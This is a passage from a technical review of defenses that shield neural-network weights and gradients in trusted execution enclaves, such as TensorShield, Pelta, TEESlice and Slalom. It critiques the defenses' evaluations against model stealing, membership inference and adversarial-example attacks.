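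The scalars need protection too. Suppose the GPU runs a scaled convolution, and the enclave then removes the scalar, applies ReLU and sends the result back to the GPU. ReLU doesn't change positive values, so an attacker who compares a value before and after this step can work out $\mu$ by division. Shen and colleagues prevent this by having the enclave multiply its results by a different secret scalar before sending them out. The attacker can then work out only a combination of the two scalars. SOTER also replaces the scalars from time to time.

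To detect tampering, the enclave sends the GPU test inputs whose correct outputs it already has. The machine's owner could learn to recognize a fixed set of tests and answer only those correctly, so the enclave combines stored tests at random to make new ones. SOTER also keeps the first two operations in the enclave, so that the owner can't tell the user's real input from a test. Shen and colleagues report that ten tests detect tampering with 99.9% probability.

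The SOTER paper reports that, across six models including a transformer, the system resisted model stealing about as well as a design that ran the whole model in an enclave. SOTER reduced the delay by up to 72.6% compared with that design, without reducing accuracy.

The scalar only weakly disguises the weights, however, because every weight in an operation has the same multiplier. An attacker can still compute the ratio between any two of them. The scalar also does little to prevent adversarial examples. Multiplying one factor in the chain-rule product by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the gradient, and FGSM uses only the sign. Any protection against FGSM would have to come from the operations that stay in the enclave.

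### The four rules on one small network

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rules on a network with four layers in sequence: a convolution (Conv1), a ReLU layer (ReLU1), a second convolution (Conv2) and a second ReLU layer (ReLU2). All the weights are in the two convolutions.

| Rule | Inside the enclave | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers (DarkneTZ) | Conv2 and ReLU2 | All of Conv1's weights, and the values that enter Conv2 |
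| First layers (Serdab) | Conv1 and ReLU1 | All of Conv2's weights, and the values that enter and leave it |
| Largest weights (Magnitude) | The largest 1% of weights, and both ReLU layers | The other 99% of the weights |
| Random layers (SOTER) | ReLU1 and Conv2, in this example | Conv1's weights, all multiplied by the same hidden scalar |

The SOTER row is a simplification, because the real system would always keep Conv1 and ReLU1 in the enclave.

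The attacker cannot calculate the exact gradient from the exposed weights alone under any of the rules, but each rule hides a different part of the calculation. Under DarkneTZ, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the values entering Conv2, but not how those values affect the answer. Under Serdab, they can calculate only how those values affect the answer. Under Magnitude, they have most of the weights for both calculations and could try to approximate the whole gradient.

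The attacker has to replace only the concealed layers, and a public base model provides a starting point. Mao and colleagues object to partial shielding in general because it leaves the exposed layers unprotected. In Zhang and colleagues' attacks, all four rules leaked far more than label-only access.

### Choosing the weights by simulating the attack

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, accept that the earlier rules fail but think shielding part of a model can still work. They argue that the weights responsible for a model's decisions aren't always at the same depth, so a fixed rule will miss some. TensorShield instead examines each trained model and selects individual tensors, which are blocks of weights such as those of a single convolution. Unlike TEESlice, which separates the private weights before training, it doesn't require special training.

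It also assumes a more capable attacker than DarkneTZ and Magnitude did in their experiments. This attacker has the public base model, knows how the defense works and can send a number of queries equal to 1% of the training set's size.

TensorShield gives each tensor $k$ a score:

$$I_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i^k}\,\Delta w_i^k\right) \times \Big(1 - \cos\big(f(M_{\text{vic}}^k),\, f(M_{\text{pub}}^k)\big)\Big)$$

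The first part estimates how much the tensor contributed to training. For each weight $w_i^k$, it multiplies the gradient of the training loss $L$ by the weight's latest change, $\Delta w_i^k$, to approximate the effect of that change on the loss. It then averages over the tensor's $n$ weights, so a tensor doesn't get a high score just because it is large.

The second part estimates how much the tensor differs from its public counterpart. The function $f$ is Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that matter to a decision. TensorShield compares the heat map for the protected model, $M_{\text{vic}}$, with that of the public base model, $M_{\text{pub}}$. If they are identical, the cosine similarity is 1 and the score is zero, however important the tensor is. Hiding the tensor would then be pointless, because the attacker can already get the same behavior from the public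 model.

TensorShield then decides how many of the highest-scoring tensors to shield:

1. It takes the public base model and replaces its weights with the protected model's exposed weights, as an attacker would.
2. It trains this surrogate on a small sample of the protected model's answers.
3. It shields more tensors until the surrogate's accuracy is within about one percentage point of what an attacker would achieve if the whole model were hidden.
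4. It tries to reduce the share of each selected tensor that it shields without losing that protection.

Training each surrogate fully would take about 100 passes through the sample. Sun and colleagues found that how quickly the loss falls early in training predicts the outcome well enough, so they stop after at most 20 passes.

TensorShield handles membership inference separately. It checks whether the values passing between layers differ between training images and other images. Where they do, it adds a random number, called a one-time mask, to hide each value outside the enclave, and the enclave later subtracts the mask's effect. The selected tensors run in the enclave or, disguised, on the GPU, whichever is faster.

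Sun and colleagues tested TensorShield with four image classifiers on four sets of images. Model stealing was on average 1.03 times as accurate as when the whole model was hidden, and membership inference was no more accurate. For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, shielding about 8% of the weights was enough. Shielding that model's last four layers, as DarkneTZ might, covered more than 85% of the weights but failed to prevent theft. On a phone-like board, TensorShield was on average 4.3 times faster than a design that ran every layer in the enclave.

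These results support the claim that shielding a carefully chosen part of the model can protect against theft as well as label-only access does, but the test favored TensorShield. Sun and colleagues used the same stealing method, Knockoff Nets, to choose the tensors and to evaluate the defense. TensorShield keeps shielding tensors until that method performs badly, so a good result against it is partly guaranteed. A different attack might extract more from the exposed weights.

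Sun and colleagues also tested only theft and membership inference, although they mention that a thief could use a stolen model to fool a self-driving car's vision system. How often a surrogate's adversarial examples fool the original has to be measured directly, because even an inaccurate surrogate could produce effective ones if it contains most of the original's weights. All four classifiers they tested were convolutional networks, and they leave language models to future work.

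## The case for hiding the gradient next to the input

Researchers built most of the partial shields above to prevent theft or protect private data. Queyrut and colleagues designed Pelta specifically to defend against adversarial examples. Like Serdab, Pelta puts a network's first operations in the enclave, but it does so to hide the final step in calculating the gradient with respect to the image, which runs through those operations. Without that step, an attacker can't finish the calculation, even if they can see the rest of the model.

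### A participant who attacks everyone's model

Pelta is for federated learning, in which many devices train one model together. A server sends the same model to every device, or client. Each client trains it on local data and returns only an update to the weights, so the users' data never leaves their devices. The server combines the updates into a new model and sends it back to the clients.

LexTech Institute's *Using enclaves against adversarial attacks in federated learning* (2023), a plain-language account by two of Pelta's designers, explains why a picture that fools one client's copy of the model will also fool the others. An update fits only one version of the model, so all clients have to hold identical copies.

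The attacker in Pelta's threat model is one of the clients. It follows the training protocol and doesn't tamper with messages, but it searches its own copy of the model for adversarial examples to use against other people's copies. It can run the model on any image and read everything outside the enclave. Queyrut and colleagues mention that a client could also damage the shared model by training on the adversarial examples it finds, but they assume a client that doesn't interfere with training.

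*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) measured how vulnerable clients are to each other without an enclave. The study divided each of three datasets among 40 clients, trained a shared model, and had the clients attack one another with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, the shared model correctly classified about 93% of normal images and none of the altered ones. Accuracy on altered inputs also fell to zero on the other two datasets, of celebrity photos and news articles.

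They then repeated the attack with a surrogate trained by the same method from a different random start. Accuracy was 2% on CIFAR-10, 13% on the celebrity photos and 25% on the news articles. Having the exact weights therefore helped the attacker, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Hiding the weights can't do much against an attacker who can train such a good surrogate. A single client usually can't, because it has only its own share of the data. Models that Kim and colleagues trained on one client's CIFAR-10 data alone reached only 38% accuracy, and attacks built on one of them barely affected the others.

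### Removing one factor from the chain rule

Suppose the enclave hides the first layer or first few layers, and let $u$ be the values that pass from them to the first exposed layer. The gradient then splits into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = J^{T}\delta, \qquad J = \frac{\partial u}{\partial x}, \qquad \delta = \nabla_u L$$

The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives of the hidden layers' output $u$ with respect to the input, so it gives the effect of each pixel on each value in $u$. The adjoint $\delta$ is the gradient that arrives at the first exposed layer, and it gives the effect of each value in $u$ on the loss. An attacker can calculate $\delta$ from the exposed layers, or read it from memory if the device is training, but can't use it to calculate how to change the pixels without $J$.

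Hiding a layer in the middle of the network fails on a device that stores gradients, even though it also removes a factor from the product. During training, the device has to send correct gradients back through the hidden layer because the layers before it need them to learn. The gradient that comes out on the hidden layer's input side already includes the missing factor, so the attacker can read it there and multiply it by the Jacobians of the earlier layers, which are all exposed. Hiding only the last layers, as DarkneTZ does, would fail in the same way.

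The hidden part therefore has to begin at the input, so that backpropagation doesn't reach any exposed layers after the hidden ones. This argument doesn't apply to a device that only runs the finished model and never computes gradients, where hiding any layer would leave a factor missing from the chain-rule product.

### An example with two pixels

Consider an image with two pixels and a first layer with two outputs, $u_1 = x_1 - 2x_2$ and $u_2 = 3x_1 + x_2$. The exposed layers give an adjoint of $(0.5, -1)$, so the loss rises when $u_1$ increases and falls when $u_2$ increases. The true gradient is

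$$\nabla_x L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2.5 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both gradient entries are negative, so an attacker using FGSM with a step of 0.1 darkens both pixels by 0.1. The loss rises by $0.1 \times 2.5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.45$.

If the enclave hides the first layer, the attacker has only the adjoint. They might apply its signs directly to the pixels, brightening the first and darkening the second. The first change lowers the loss by 0.25 and the second raises it by 0.2, so the image becomes slightly harder to misclassify. The attacker knows how they want to change $u_1$ and $u_2$, but not which pixel changes would do it.

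Now suppose the attacker has a public model whose first layer is close to the hidden one, with rows $(0.9, -1.8)$ and $(2.7, 1.1)$ instead of $(1, -2)$ and $(3, 1)$. They multiply the real adjoint by the public model's first layer and get $(-2.25, -2)$.

| What the attacker uses | Gradient or substitute | Change to the pixels | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real first layer | (-2.5, -2) | (-0.1, -0.1) | +0.45 |
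| The adjoint alone | (0.5, -1) | (+0.1, -0.1) | -0.05 |
| A close public stand-in | (-2.25, -2) | (-0.1, -0.1) | +0.45 |

The stand-in's weights are all about 10% off, yet the attack is as strong as with the real weights because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. In an image with thousands of pixels, some signs would be wrong, which would weaken the attack a little. Pelta's protection therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can find or train a reasonable copy of the first layers.

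### Which values go into the enclave

Pelta has to hide more than $J$, because an attacker could often rebuild $J$ from other values. If a layer only multiplies its input by weights, $J$ is the table of weights, so Pelta has to hide the weights too. It also has to hide the intermediate values, since someone who knows an operation's input and output may be able to work out the weights.

Pelta's algorithm treats the model as a graph in which each value points back to its parents, the values that produced it. The input image and the weights have no parents.

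1. The defender chooses how much of the model to hide by selecting the deepest values that should stay secret.
2. The algorithm puts each selected value in the enclave and looks up its parents.
3. It hides the parents in turn and continues back toward the input, so that the weights and intermediate results along the way also end up in the enclave.
4. Where a derivative connects a value to the input, the algorithm hides that derivative as well. If the device doesn't store gradients, there is nothing to hide and it skips this step.

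The attacker changes only the image, so the attack doesn't use derivatives with respect to the weights, and Pelta doesn't need to hide them. Hiding some of the derivatives that lead to the input would be enough to distort the gradient, but Queyrut and colleagues hide them all to be safe.

They applied this to three families of image classifiers. In a Vision Transformer (ViT), the enclave runs the first steps, which cut the image into square patches, multiply each patch by an embedding matrix and add numbers that encode its position. In ResNets, which are convolutional networks, the enclave runs the first convolution, a normalization step and a ReLU. In Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are larger relatives of ResNet, it runs the first convolution and the padding that follows.

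The weak point is the boundary between the hidden and exposed layers. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden layers' final output has to leave the enclave because the exposed layers need it. In the two-pixel example, the attacker could submit the image $(1, 0)$ and receive $(1, 3)$, the first column of weights, then submit $(0, 1)$ to get the second. Queyrut and colleagues argue that the attacker can't recover the hidden values with certainty if the enclave contains two learned operations in a row, or one that discards information.

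This argument looks doubtful for the ViT models. Together, the hidden operations multiply each patch by a matrix and add a constant. An attacker could submit a blank patch, then the same patch with one number changed, and subtract the two outputs. The constant cancels, leaving one row of the embedding matrix. A patch in ViT-L/16, the largest transformer Queyrut and colleagues tested, has 16 × 16 pixels with three color values each, or 768 numbers. If the attacker can read the output as it leaves the enclave, 769 patches would reveal the whole matrix and with it the Jacobian, and a single image contains many patches. The shield on the BiT models seems to have the same weakness, because a convolution followed by padding also only multiplies the input by fixed weights. They didn't test an attack of this kind.

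A defender could move more layers into the enclave until the hidden part is no longer so simple. That would rule out the subtraction trick, but *TEESlice* (2024) and *TBNet* (2024) warn that an attacker who records what enters and leaves an enclave can train substitute layers that behave like the hidden ones.

### Tests on single models

Queyrut and colleagues tested Pelta on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and the larger photos of ImageNet. They selected 1,000 images from each that the models classified correctly, so robust accuracy would be 100% without an attack. They used five attacks on single models, including FGSM and PGD. The momentum iterative method (MIM) resembles PGD but also uses the direction of earlier steps. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size and can return to the best point it has found. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a small change that produces a wrong answer,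 instead of working within a fixed limit. The attacks with a fixed limit could change each color value in the two CIFAR sets by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of its 255 steps.

The adjoint usually has a different shape from the image, so the attacker can't apply its signs directly to the pixels as in the two-pixel example. In the tests, the attacker converted it to the image's shape with a transposed convolution, which spreads each number in the adjoint over a small area of the image. The convolution's weights were random and untrained.

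These are the results on CIFAR-10 for one model from each family, with robust accuracy before and after shielding:

| Attack | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-56 | BiT-M-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.2% → 99.3% | 23.9% → 75.6% | 84.8% → 90.9% |
| PGD | 1.2% → 99.2% | 0.0% → 81.3% | 0.0% → 74.1% |
| MIM | 6.2% → 98.7% | 0.0% → 95.9% | 0.0% → 83.1% |
| C&W | 0.0% → 99.1% | 0.0% → 95.2% | 0.0% → 98.0% |
| APGD | 0.0% → 90.6% | 0.0% → 57.1% | 0.0% → 57.3% |

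The shield made a large difference in almost every case but protected the transformer much better than the convolutional networks. Random noise within the same limit fooled BiT only about 1% of the time. The APGD attacker, without the first layers, fooled it 43% of the time, so the adjoint must still have contained useful information.

Queyrut and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A convolution preserves an image's layout, so values in the top left corner of the adjoint mostly relate to pixels in the top left corner of the image. An attacker can therefore find the right areas even with crude upsampling. A ViT's embedding matrix mixes all the pixels in a patch, which destroys the layout within it. The researchers recommend putting more layers of convolutional networks in the enclave, but they did not test how many would be enough.

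APGD probably also helped by returning to the best point it had found, which lets an attacker with a poor idea of which way to change the input make progress by trial and error. On ImageNet, where the attacks could make changes twice as large, the shielded models had robust accuracies between 67% and 87% against APGD.

### Attacking two models at once

Adversarial examples made for a transformer rarely fool a convolutional network, and vice versa. A defender can exploit this with an ensemble, a group of models used together. Queyrut and colleagues paired ViT-L/16 with a BiT model and sent each image to one of the two at random, so the attacker had to fool both to be sure of success.

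The Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) does this by combining the two models' gradients. At each step, the attacker moves every pixel by a small amount in the direction given by the sign of

$$G = \alpha\,\nabla_x L_{\text{BiT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\varphi \odot \nabla_x L_{\text{ViT}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight given to each model, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The attacker calculates the map $\varphi$ from the transformer's attention weights and the image. This map emphasizes the parts of the image that matter most to the transformer. When the enclave hides a model's first layers, the attacker replaces that model's gradient with its upsampled adjoint.

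Queyrut and colleagues ran SAGA with neither model shielded, with one shielded and with both. The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Shielded | ViT-L/16 | BiT-M-R101x3 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.1% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| ViT-L/16 only | 99.2% | 0.3% | 49.7% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 only | 14.1% | 78.9% | 46.4% |
| Both | 99.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Shielding both models reduced the attack's success to about that of random noise. Shielding only one left the other worse off than if neither had a shield. Without a useful gradient from the shielded model, the attack optimizes against the exposed one instead of balancing the two. BiT's robust accuracy fell from 25.2% to 0.3% when only the transformer had a shield. The ensemble still did better than without any shielding, but only because half the images went to the shielded model.

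The protection was weaker on harder images. With both models shielded, the ensemble's robust accuracy rose from 12.2% to 90.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 10.8% to 87.0% on ImageNet. The partner model on ImageNet was a larger BiT, which SAGA still fooled almost a quarter of the time, whereas random noise never did.

*Pelta*, an earlier workshop paper (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023), reports exactly the same robust accuracies for the CIFAR-10 ensemble, although its shield on BiT was slightly different. The later paper probably reuses these figures, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

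### What the tests leave out

Queyrut and colleagues simulated an enclave in these experiments by withholding the hidden values from the attack program. The code that Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber released covers only the SAGA attack on the CIFAR-10 ensemble, and they ran their defenses on a single data-center GPU. The results therefore apply to an attacker who lacks the hidden values, but the experiments did not test whether a phone can keep those values secret.

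They also calculated the enclave's memory use instead of measuring it. For ViT-L/16, they estimated that the shield covers 1.34% of the model and needs 15.16 MB, which would fit in the 30 MB they give as a typical limit for TrustZone. For BiT-M-R101x3, they estimated 65.20 KB, but the workshop paper gives 16.95 MB, about 260 times as much. The slightly different shield may explain some of that gap, but the estimates need checking on a real device.

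Each time the model runs, the device has to switch into the enclave and out again, which Queyrut and colleagues expect to take between a few microseconds and a few milliseconds. They leave the measurement to future work. Training would require more work, because the enclave would have to compute gradients for the hidden weights and send them to the server. Queyrut and colleagues suggest sending the gradients less often, averaged over more data.

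The LexTech Institute article overstates the results. It reports that hiding less than 0.01% of a model was enough to mitigate the attacks, but that is true only of the BiT models, which were among the less well protected. The two transformers with published estimates needed 1.34% and 3.61% hidden. The article also applies the results to stickers on road signs. The experiments tested slight changes across whole photos, whereas a sticker changes a small area drastically and has to work from different distances and angles.

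### An attacker who can guess the first layers

The most important assumption is that the attacker knows nothing about the hidden layers. The random upsampling in the tests represents such an attacker. A more determined attacker would run images through the real model but use a stand-in for the hidden layers to calculate gradients. Researchers developed this technique, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), to show that defenses that only block gradients are fragile.

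Queyrut and colleagues accept that BPDA exposes a fundamental weakness of such defenses, but they give two reasons why it would be hard to use against Pelta. First, the attacker has little time before the server replaces the model with a new version. Second, an attacker who knows nothing about the first layers would have to train a stand-in from scratch. They argue that this gets harder as the hidden part grows, until it takes as much computing power as the federated system itself has.

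The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because once the model works well, each training round probably changes the first layers only slightly. A stand-in from an earlier round would still produce mostly correct signs, and the two-pixel example shows that it doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. As for computing power, Pelta is appealing because the hidden part is very small, but that also makes it easier to imitate.

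The second reason fails if the model started from a public one, since an attacker can take the missing layers from the public model. This is common, and Queyrut and colleagues mention fine-tuning pre-trained transformers as a use of federated learning. Sun and colleagues consider it realistic that someone attacking a model on a user's device has the public base model. The public model may be enough even without the exposed layers. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, built adversarial examples using only the public part of 352 fine-tuned image classifiers, and report that these often worked nearly as well as white-box attacks. They did not test Pelta, but its shield would not stop this method, because the attacker can build the examples without the protected copy.

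Queyrut and colleagues leave both a public stand-in and a trained one for future work. They note that a defender can avoid the public stand-in by training the first layers privately. That would probably lose some of the benefit of starting from a public model, because the later layers have learned to work with the original first layers.

### Attacks that don't need the gradient

Pelta doesn't protect against black-box attacks, and its attacker is in a better position than an ordinary black-box attacker. The last layers are outside the enclave, so the attacker can read the confidence scores and calculate the loss for any image. They can also run their own copy of the model as often as the device allows, without the server noticing. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so estimating its full gradient from the scores would take 3,073 runs of the model. That is slower than reading the gradient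 from memory, but the attacker has to do it only for the few images they want to use.

Kim and colleagues studied another remedy for the same problem, giving clients different models. In personalized federated learning, clients still learn from one another, but each adapts the model to its own data. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack by another client from zero to 13%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 93% to 76%. They improved on this by also training the models on adversarial examples. Neither measure needs an enclave, and Pelta doesn't interfere with software defenses, so a developer could use them with Pelta. Queyrut and colleagues suggest testing such combinations.

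Searches found no independent replication of Pelta's results and no published attack specifically on it, though they did not cover every paper that cites it. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) describes Pelta as making adversarial examples harder to craft, but only in a survey of related work, without new tests. The evidence for Pelta therefore still comes from its designers, who tested it against an attacker that did not try to learn what the enclave was hiding.

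## The case for separating or disguising the private weights

Fine-tuning on private data usually changes every weight in a model. Zhang and colleagues think this is why rules for choosing which layers to shield keep failing, because any layers left outside the enclave contain something learned from the private data. A developer can avoid this by separating the weights before training, so that private data never changes the ones outside the enclave. Or the developer can train the model as usual and disguise the weights before they leave the enclave.

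### Public early layers, private last layers

Schlögl and Böhme's 2020 design, eNNclave, separates the private weights from the public ones. It keeps the general-purpose early layers of a public model unchanged and trains only the last layers on the private data. These last layers run in the enclave. The weights outside it are already public, so reading them reveals nothing about the private data. Their VGG-16 image classifier has about 14 million public weights and 5 million private ones.

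DarkneTZ also puts the last layers in the enclave, so the two designs look alike once they are running. However, DarkneTZ's exposed layers may have been trained on the private data, while eNNclave's were not.

In eNNclave, data enters the enclave once and only the answer comes out, so an attacker can't record what passes between the hidden layers.

Keeping the early layers fixed reduces accuracy, because they can't adapt to the new task. Schlögl and Böhme measured this by training the same models with the early layers either fixed or free to change. On photos of indoor scenes in 67 categories, fixing them reduced accuracy from 59.7% to 57.1%. When the public model had been trained specifically on photos of places, the drop was from 62.9% to 60.1%. On a small text task, predicting the star ratings of CD reviews, accuracy fell from 48.5% to 47.0%.

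Zhang and colleagues later reported a much larger loss, averaging 34% across their own models and datasets. Their version had less room to adapt because it kept only the last layer private, whereas Schlögl and Böhme trained three layers with weights. The 34% figure is also doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues describe it as about ten times the loss of their own design, TEESlice, which they put at 0.34%. Ten times that loss would be 3.4%, close to the 3% to 4.5% of original accuracy that Schlögl and Böhme's models lost.

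### Training private slices beside a public model

TEESlice (Zhang et al., 2023) lets the private data influence the model at every depth. It keeps a whole public model, called the backbone, unchanged and adds small private blocks called slices. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and contributes to the input of a later one. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into.

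The difficulty is to find a set of slices that is small enough for the enclave but large enough to learn the task. TEESlice starts with too many and removes the least useful ones:

1. It adds a slice between every two backbone layers that are fewer than three layers apart. Each slice's output is multiplied by an importance score. The developer trains the slices and the scores together on the private data, using a loss function that penalizes both errors and size.
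2. It removes every slice with a score below 0.05.
3. It measures the model's accuracy. If this is within 1% of what an ordinary fine-tuned model achieves, it saves a copy and then removes a fixed number of the lowest-scoring slices. Otherwise, it removes nothing.
4. It trains the remaining slices again and returns to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, it returns the last copy it saved.

The 1% limit is relative, so if the ordinary model has an accuracy of 80%, the accuracy with slices has to stay above 79.2%.

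TensorShield has to simulate an attack to decide how much to shield, but TEESlice only has to check accuracy, because it puts every weight trained on the private data in the enclave, however many slices remain. The enclave also runs the backbone's non-linear steps, such as ReLU, while the GPU runs the linear layers, which make up most of the computation. On average, the enclave did about 5% of the computation, and model stealing worked only slightly better than against a fully hidden model.

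### What separation costs in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuned models with their TEESlice replacements on four sets of images. STL10 contains photos of objects and UTKFace contains faces. The accuracies before and after separation were:

| Original model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.7% → 86.4% | 56.5% → 62.0% | 76.5% → 80.2% | 89.4% → 88.9% |
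| ResNet18 | 95.5% → 93.7% | 79.9% → 76.8% | 87.5% → 86.2% | 87.0% → 88.2% |
| VGG16 | 91.6% → 93.1% | 73.0% → 73.1% | 89.7% → 89.4% | 89.2% → 89.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that TEESlice does not reduce accuracy. They found no statistically significant difference between the original models and the replacements when they left out AlexNet.

The table is less reassuring than that conclusion. Every replacement has a ResNet18 backbone, so AlexNet improves mainly because a stronger network replaced it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The ResNet18 row is the fairest comparison because the original model and the backbone have the same architecture. In that row, accuracy fell on three of the four datasets, by 1.5% to 3.9% of its original value. All three losses exceed the 1% limit, so the loop should have rejected those models. The final figures therefore presumably come from a different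 measurement.

Mao and colleagues found similar losses when they compared TEESlice with their own design. With ResNet18, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.7% to 71.5% on CIFAR-100. They built their software on TEESlice's code, so this isn't a fully independent check, but it suggests that the losses are real. Many developers would probably accept losses this small.

Separation assumes that a suitable public backbone exists, as it often does for image classifiers and specialized language models. The extended *TEESlice* paper from 2024 applies the method to language models using LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. LoRA fits this approach well because it already keeps the private weights apart. But a company that trains a leading model from scratch has no public version of it to leave outside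 the enclave. It would have to build on a weaker public model and try to make up the difference in capability with slices.

*TBNet* separates an already trained model, but less completely. It makes two copies, one inside the enclave and one outside, and trains them together so that the outside copy's results feed into the inside one. It then removes the less important parts of both. Data travels only into the enclave, so an attacker can't observe the results of the hidden layers inside it. However, the outside copy starts from the private model's weights and keeps some of what they learned. TBNet therefore needs evidence that an attacker can't make use of what remains, whereas TEESlice avoids this need by keeping only public weights outside.

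### Hiding the values that leave the enclave

TEESlice passes values between the enclave and the GPU throughout the calculation. An attacker could use these values to imitate the slices, so TEESlice hides them with a method from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018).

The enclave adds a one-time mask to each value before sending it to the GPU. Suppose the value is 7, the layer multiplies it by a weight of 3, and the mask is 50. All calculations are modulo 101, so they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

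1. Before the query arrives, the enclave calculates the mask's effect on the layer: 50 × 3 = 150, which leaves 49.
2. During the query, the enclave sends the GPU 7 + 50 = 57.
3. The GPU calculates 57 × 3 = 171, which leaves 70, and returns it.
4. The enclave subtracts 49 and gets 21, the correct answer to 7 × 3.

The number the GPU receives reveals nothing about the 7. The mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the GPU is equally likely to receive any of those numbers, whatever the real value is. Without the modulus, a large sum would narrow down the real value. A sum of 105, for example, could only come from a value of at least 5.

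This method requires whole numbers, and the modulus must be larger than any actual result, or the result will wrap around and be wrong. Slalom therefore multiplies weights and inputs by 256, rounds them and uses a modulus of 16,777,213. The rounding reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point in Tramèr and Boneh's tests.

Masks work only for linear steps, where the mask's effect can be calculated separately and subtracted. For nonlinear steps such as ReLU, this subtraction can give the wrong result. If the value is -7 and the mask is 50, ReLU leaves their sum, 43, unchanged. Subtracting ReLU's output for the mask alone, 50, gives -7, but the correct answer is 0. The enclave therefore has to run nonlinear steps itself. Tramèr and Boneh estimate that these steps account for only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG-16.

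Calculating a mask's effect takes as much work as running the layer on the real value, so the method saves time during a query only if this work is done in advance. In TEESlice, either the enclave or the model's provider can do it.

Reusing a mask would save that work but reveal information about the values. If the enclave uses the mask 50 for the values 7 and 12, the GPU receives 57 and 62. The attacker can subtract one from the other to learn that the real values differ by 5. If they already know the first value, they can also work out the mask and the second value. The owner of a device is in a good position to do this because they choose the model's inputs.

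Even a fresh mask hides only the values passing through the layer. The GPU needs the weight 3 for its computation, so anyone who controls the GPU can read that weight. Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom to hide a user's data from a server that already has the model, and don't claim that it hides the model. Masks are enough for TEESlice only because the weights it puts on the GPU are public.

### Checking the GPU's answers

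The machine's owner could also make the GPU return false results. The enclave would pass these to the private slices, giving the owner some control over their inputs. Slalom and TEESlice detect false results with Freivalds' algorithm, which checks a matrix multiplication without repeating it.

Suppose a layer multiplies an input of 7 by two weights, 3 and 5, so the correct outputs are 21 and 35. (This example leaves out the modulus.) In advance, the enclave picks two secret random numbers, say 2 and 9, and uses them to combine the weights: 3 × 2 + 5 × 9 = 51. When the GPU returns its outputs, the enclave removes the masks and combines the outputs the same way: 21 × 2 + 35 × 9 = 357. If the outputs are correct, this total must equal the input times the combined weights, and 7 × 51 is also 357. If the first output had come back as 22, the total would have been 359 and the enclave would have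 detected the error.

In general, for an input $x$, a weight matrix $W$, a claimed output $y$ and a secret random vector $s$, the enclave checks that

$$y^{T}s = x^{T}(Ws)$$

It calculates $Ws$ once in advance. Each check then takes one multiplication for every number in the input and output, whereas recomputing a fully connected layer would take one for every weight.

Some wrong answers pass the check. In the example, outputs of 30 and 33 also give 357. But the owner could find such an answer only by luck, because they don't know the secret numbers. If each secret number can take $k$ possible values, a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most $1/k$. The enclave can reduce this probability by repeating the check with different secret numbers. It can also reuse the same secret numbers for later queries, although the chance of missing at least one error increases with the number of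 checks.

### Shuffling, scaling and adding noise

Disguising the weights lets a developer protect an already trained model without replacing any of its layers with public ones. The developer or the enclave changes the weights so that only someone with a set of secret numbers can recover the originals. The GPU calculates with the disguised weights, and the enclave corrects the results.

A public base model helps with separation but can make disguise easier to undo. If the private model is a fine-tuned version of it, most weights have probably changed only a little, so an attacker can look for the public weights that best match the disguised ones. Disguise therefore protects the private weights only if the attacker can't make that match.

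Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *ShadowNet*, applied this approach to image classifiers on phones. ShadowNet disguises each of a convolution's small grids of weights, called kernels:

$$\hat{w}_i = \lambda_i w_i + f_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the original kernel, $\lambda_i$ is a secret scalar and $f_i$ is a kernel of random numbers. For a single weight of 3, a scalar of 2 and a random number of 5, the disguised weight is 11. If the input is 7, the GPU returns 77 for the disguised weight and 35 for the random number. The enclave subtracts 35 from 77, divides by 2 and gets 21.

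The GPU has to run the random kernels too, so they are also outside the enclave. In one example, a layer grows from 64 kernels to 76, which suggests that 12 random kernels are mixed in. The secrecy seems to depend on the attacker not knowing which kernels are random or how they relate to the rest. ShadowNet uses a weaker disguise for depthwise convolutions, a lighter type of layer in some phone models. It only shuffles their kernels and multiplies each by a secret scalar.

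In ShadowNet, the enclave runs the non-linear steps and masks the values passing between layers. Sun and colleagues aimed to limit attackers to what they could learn from queries, plus some details of the architecture, and they support this with a formal security analysis. But Zhang and colleagues report recovering 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights using a public model.

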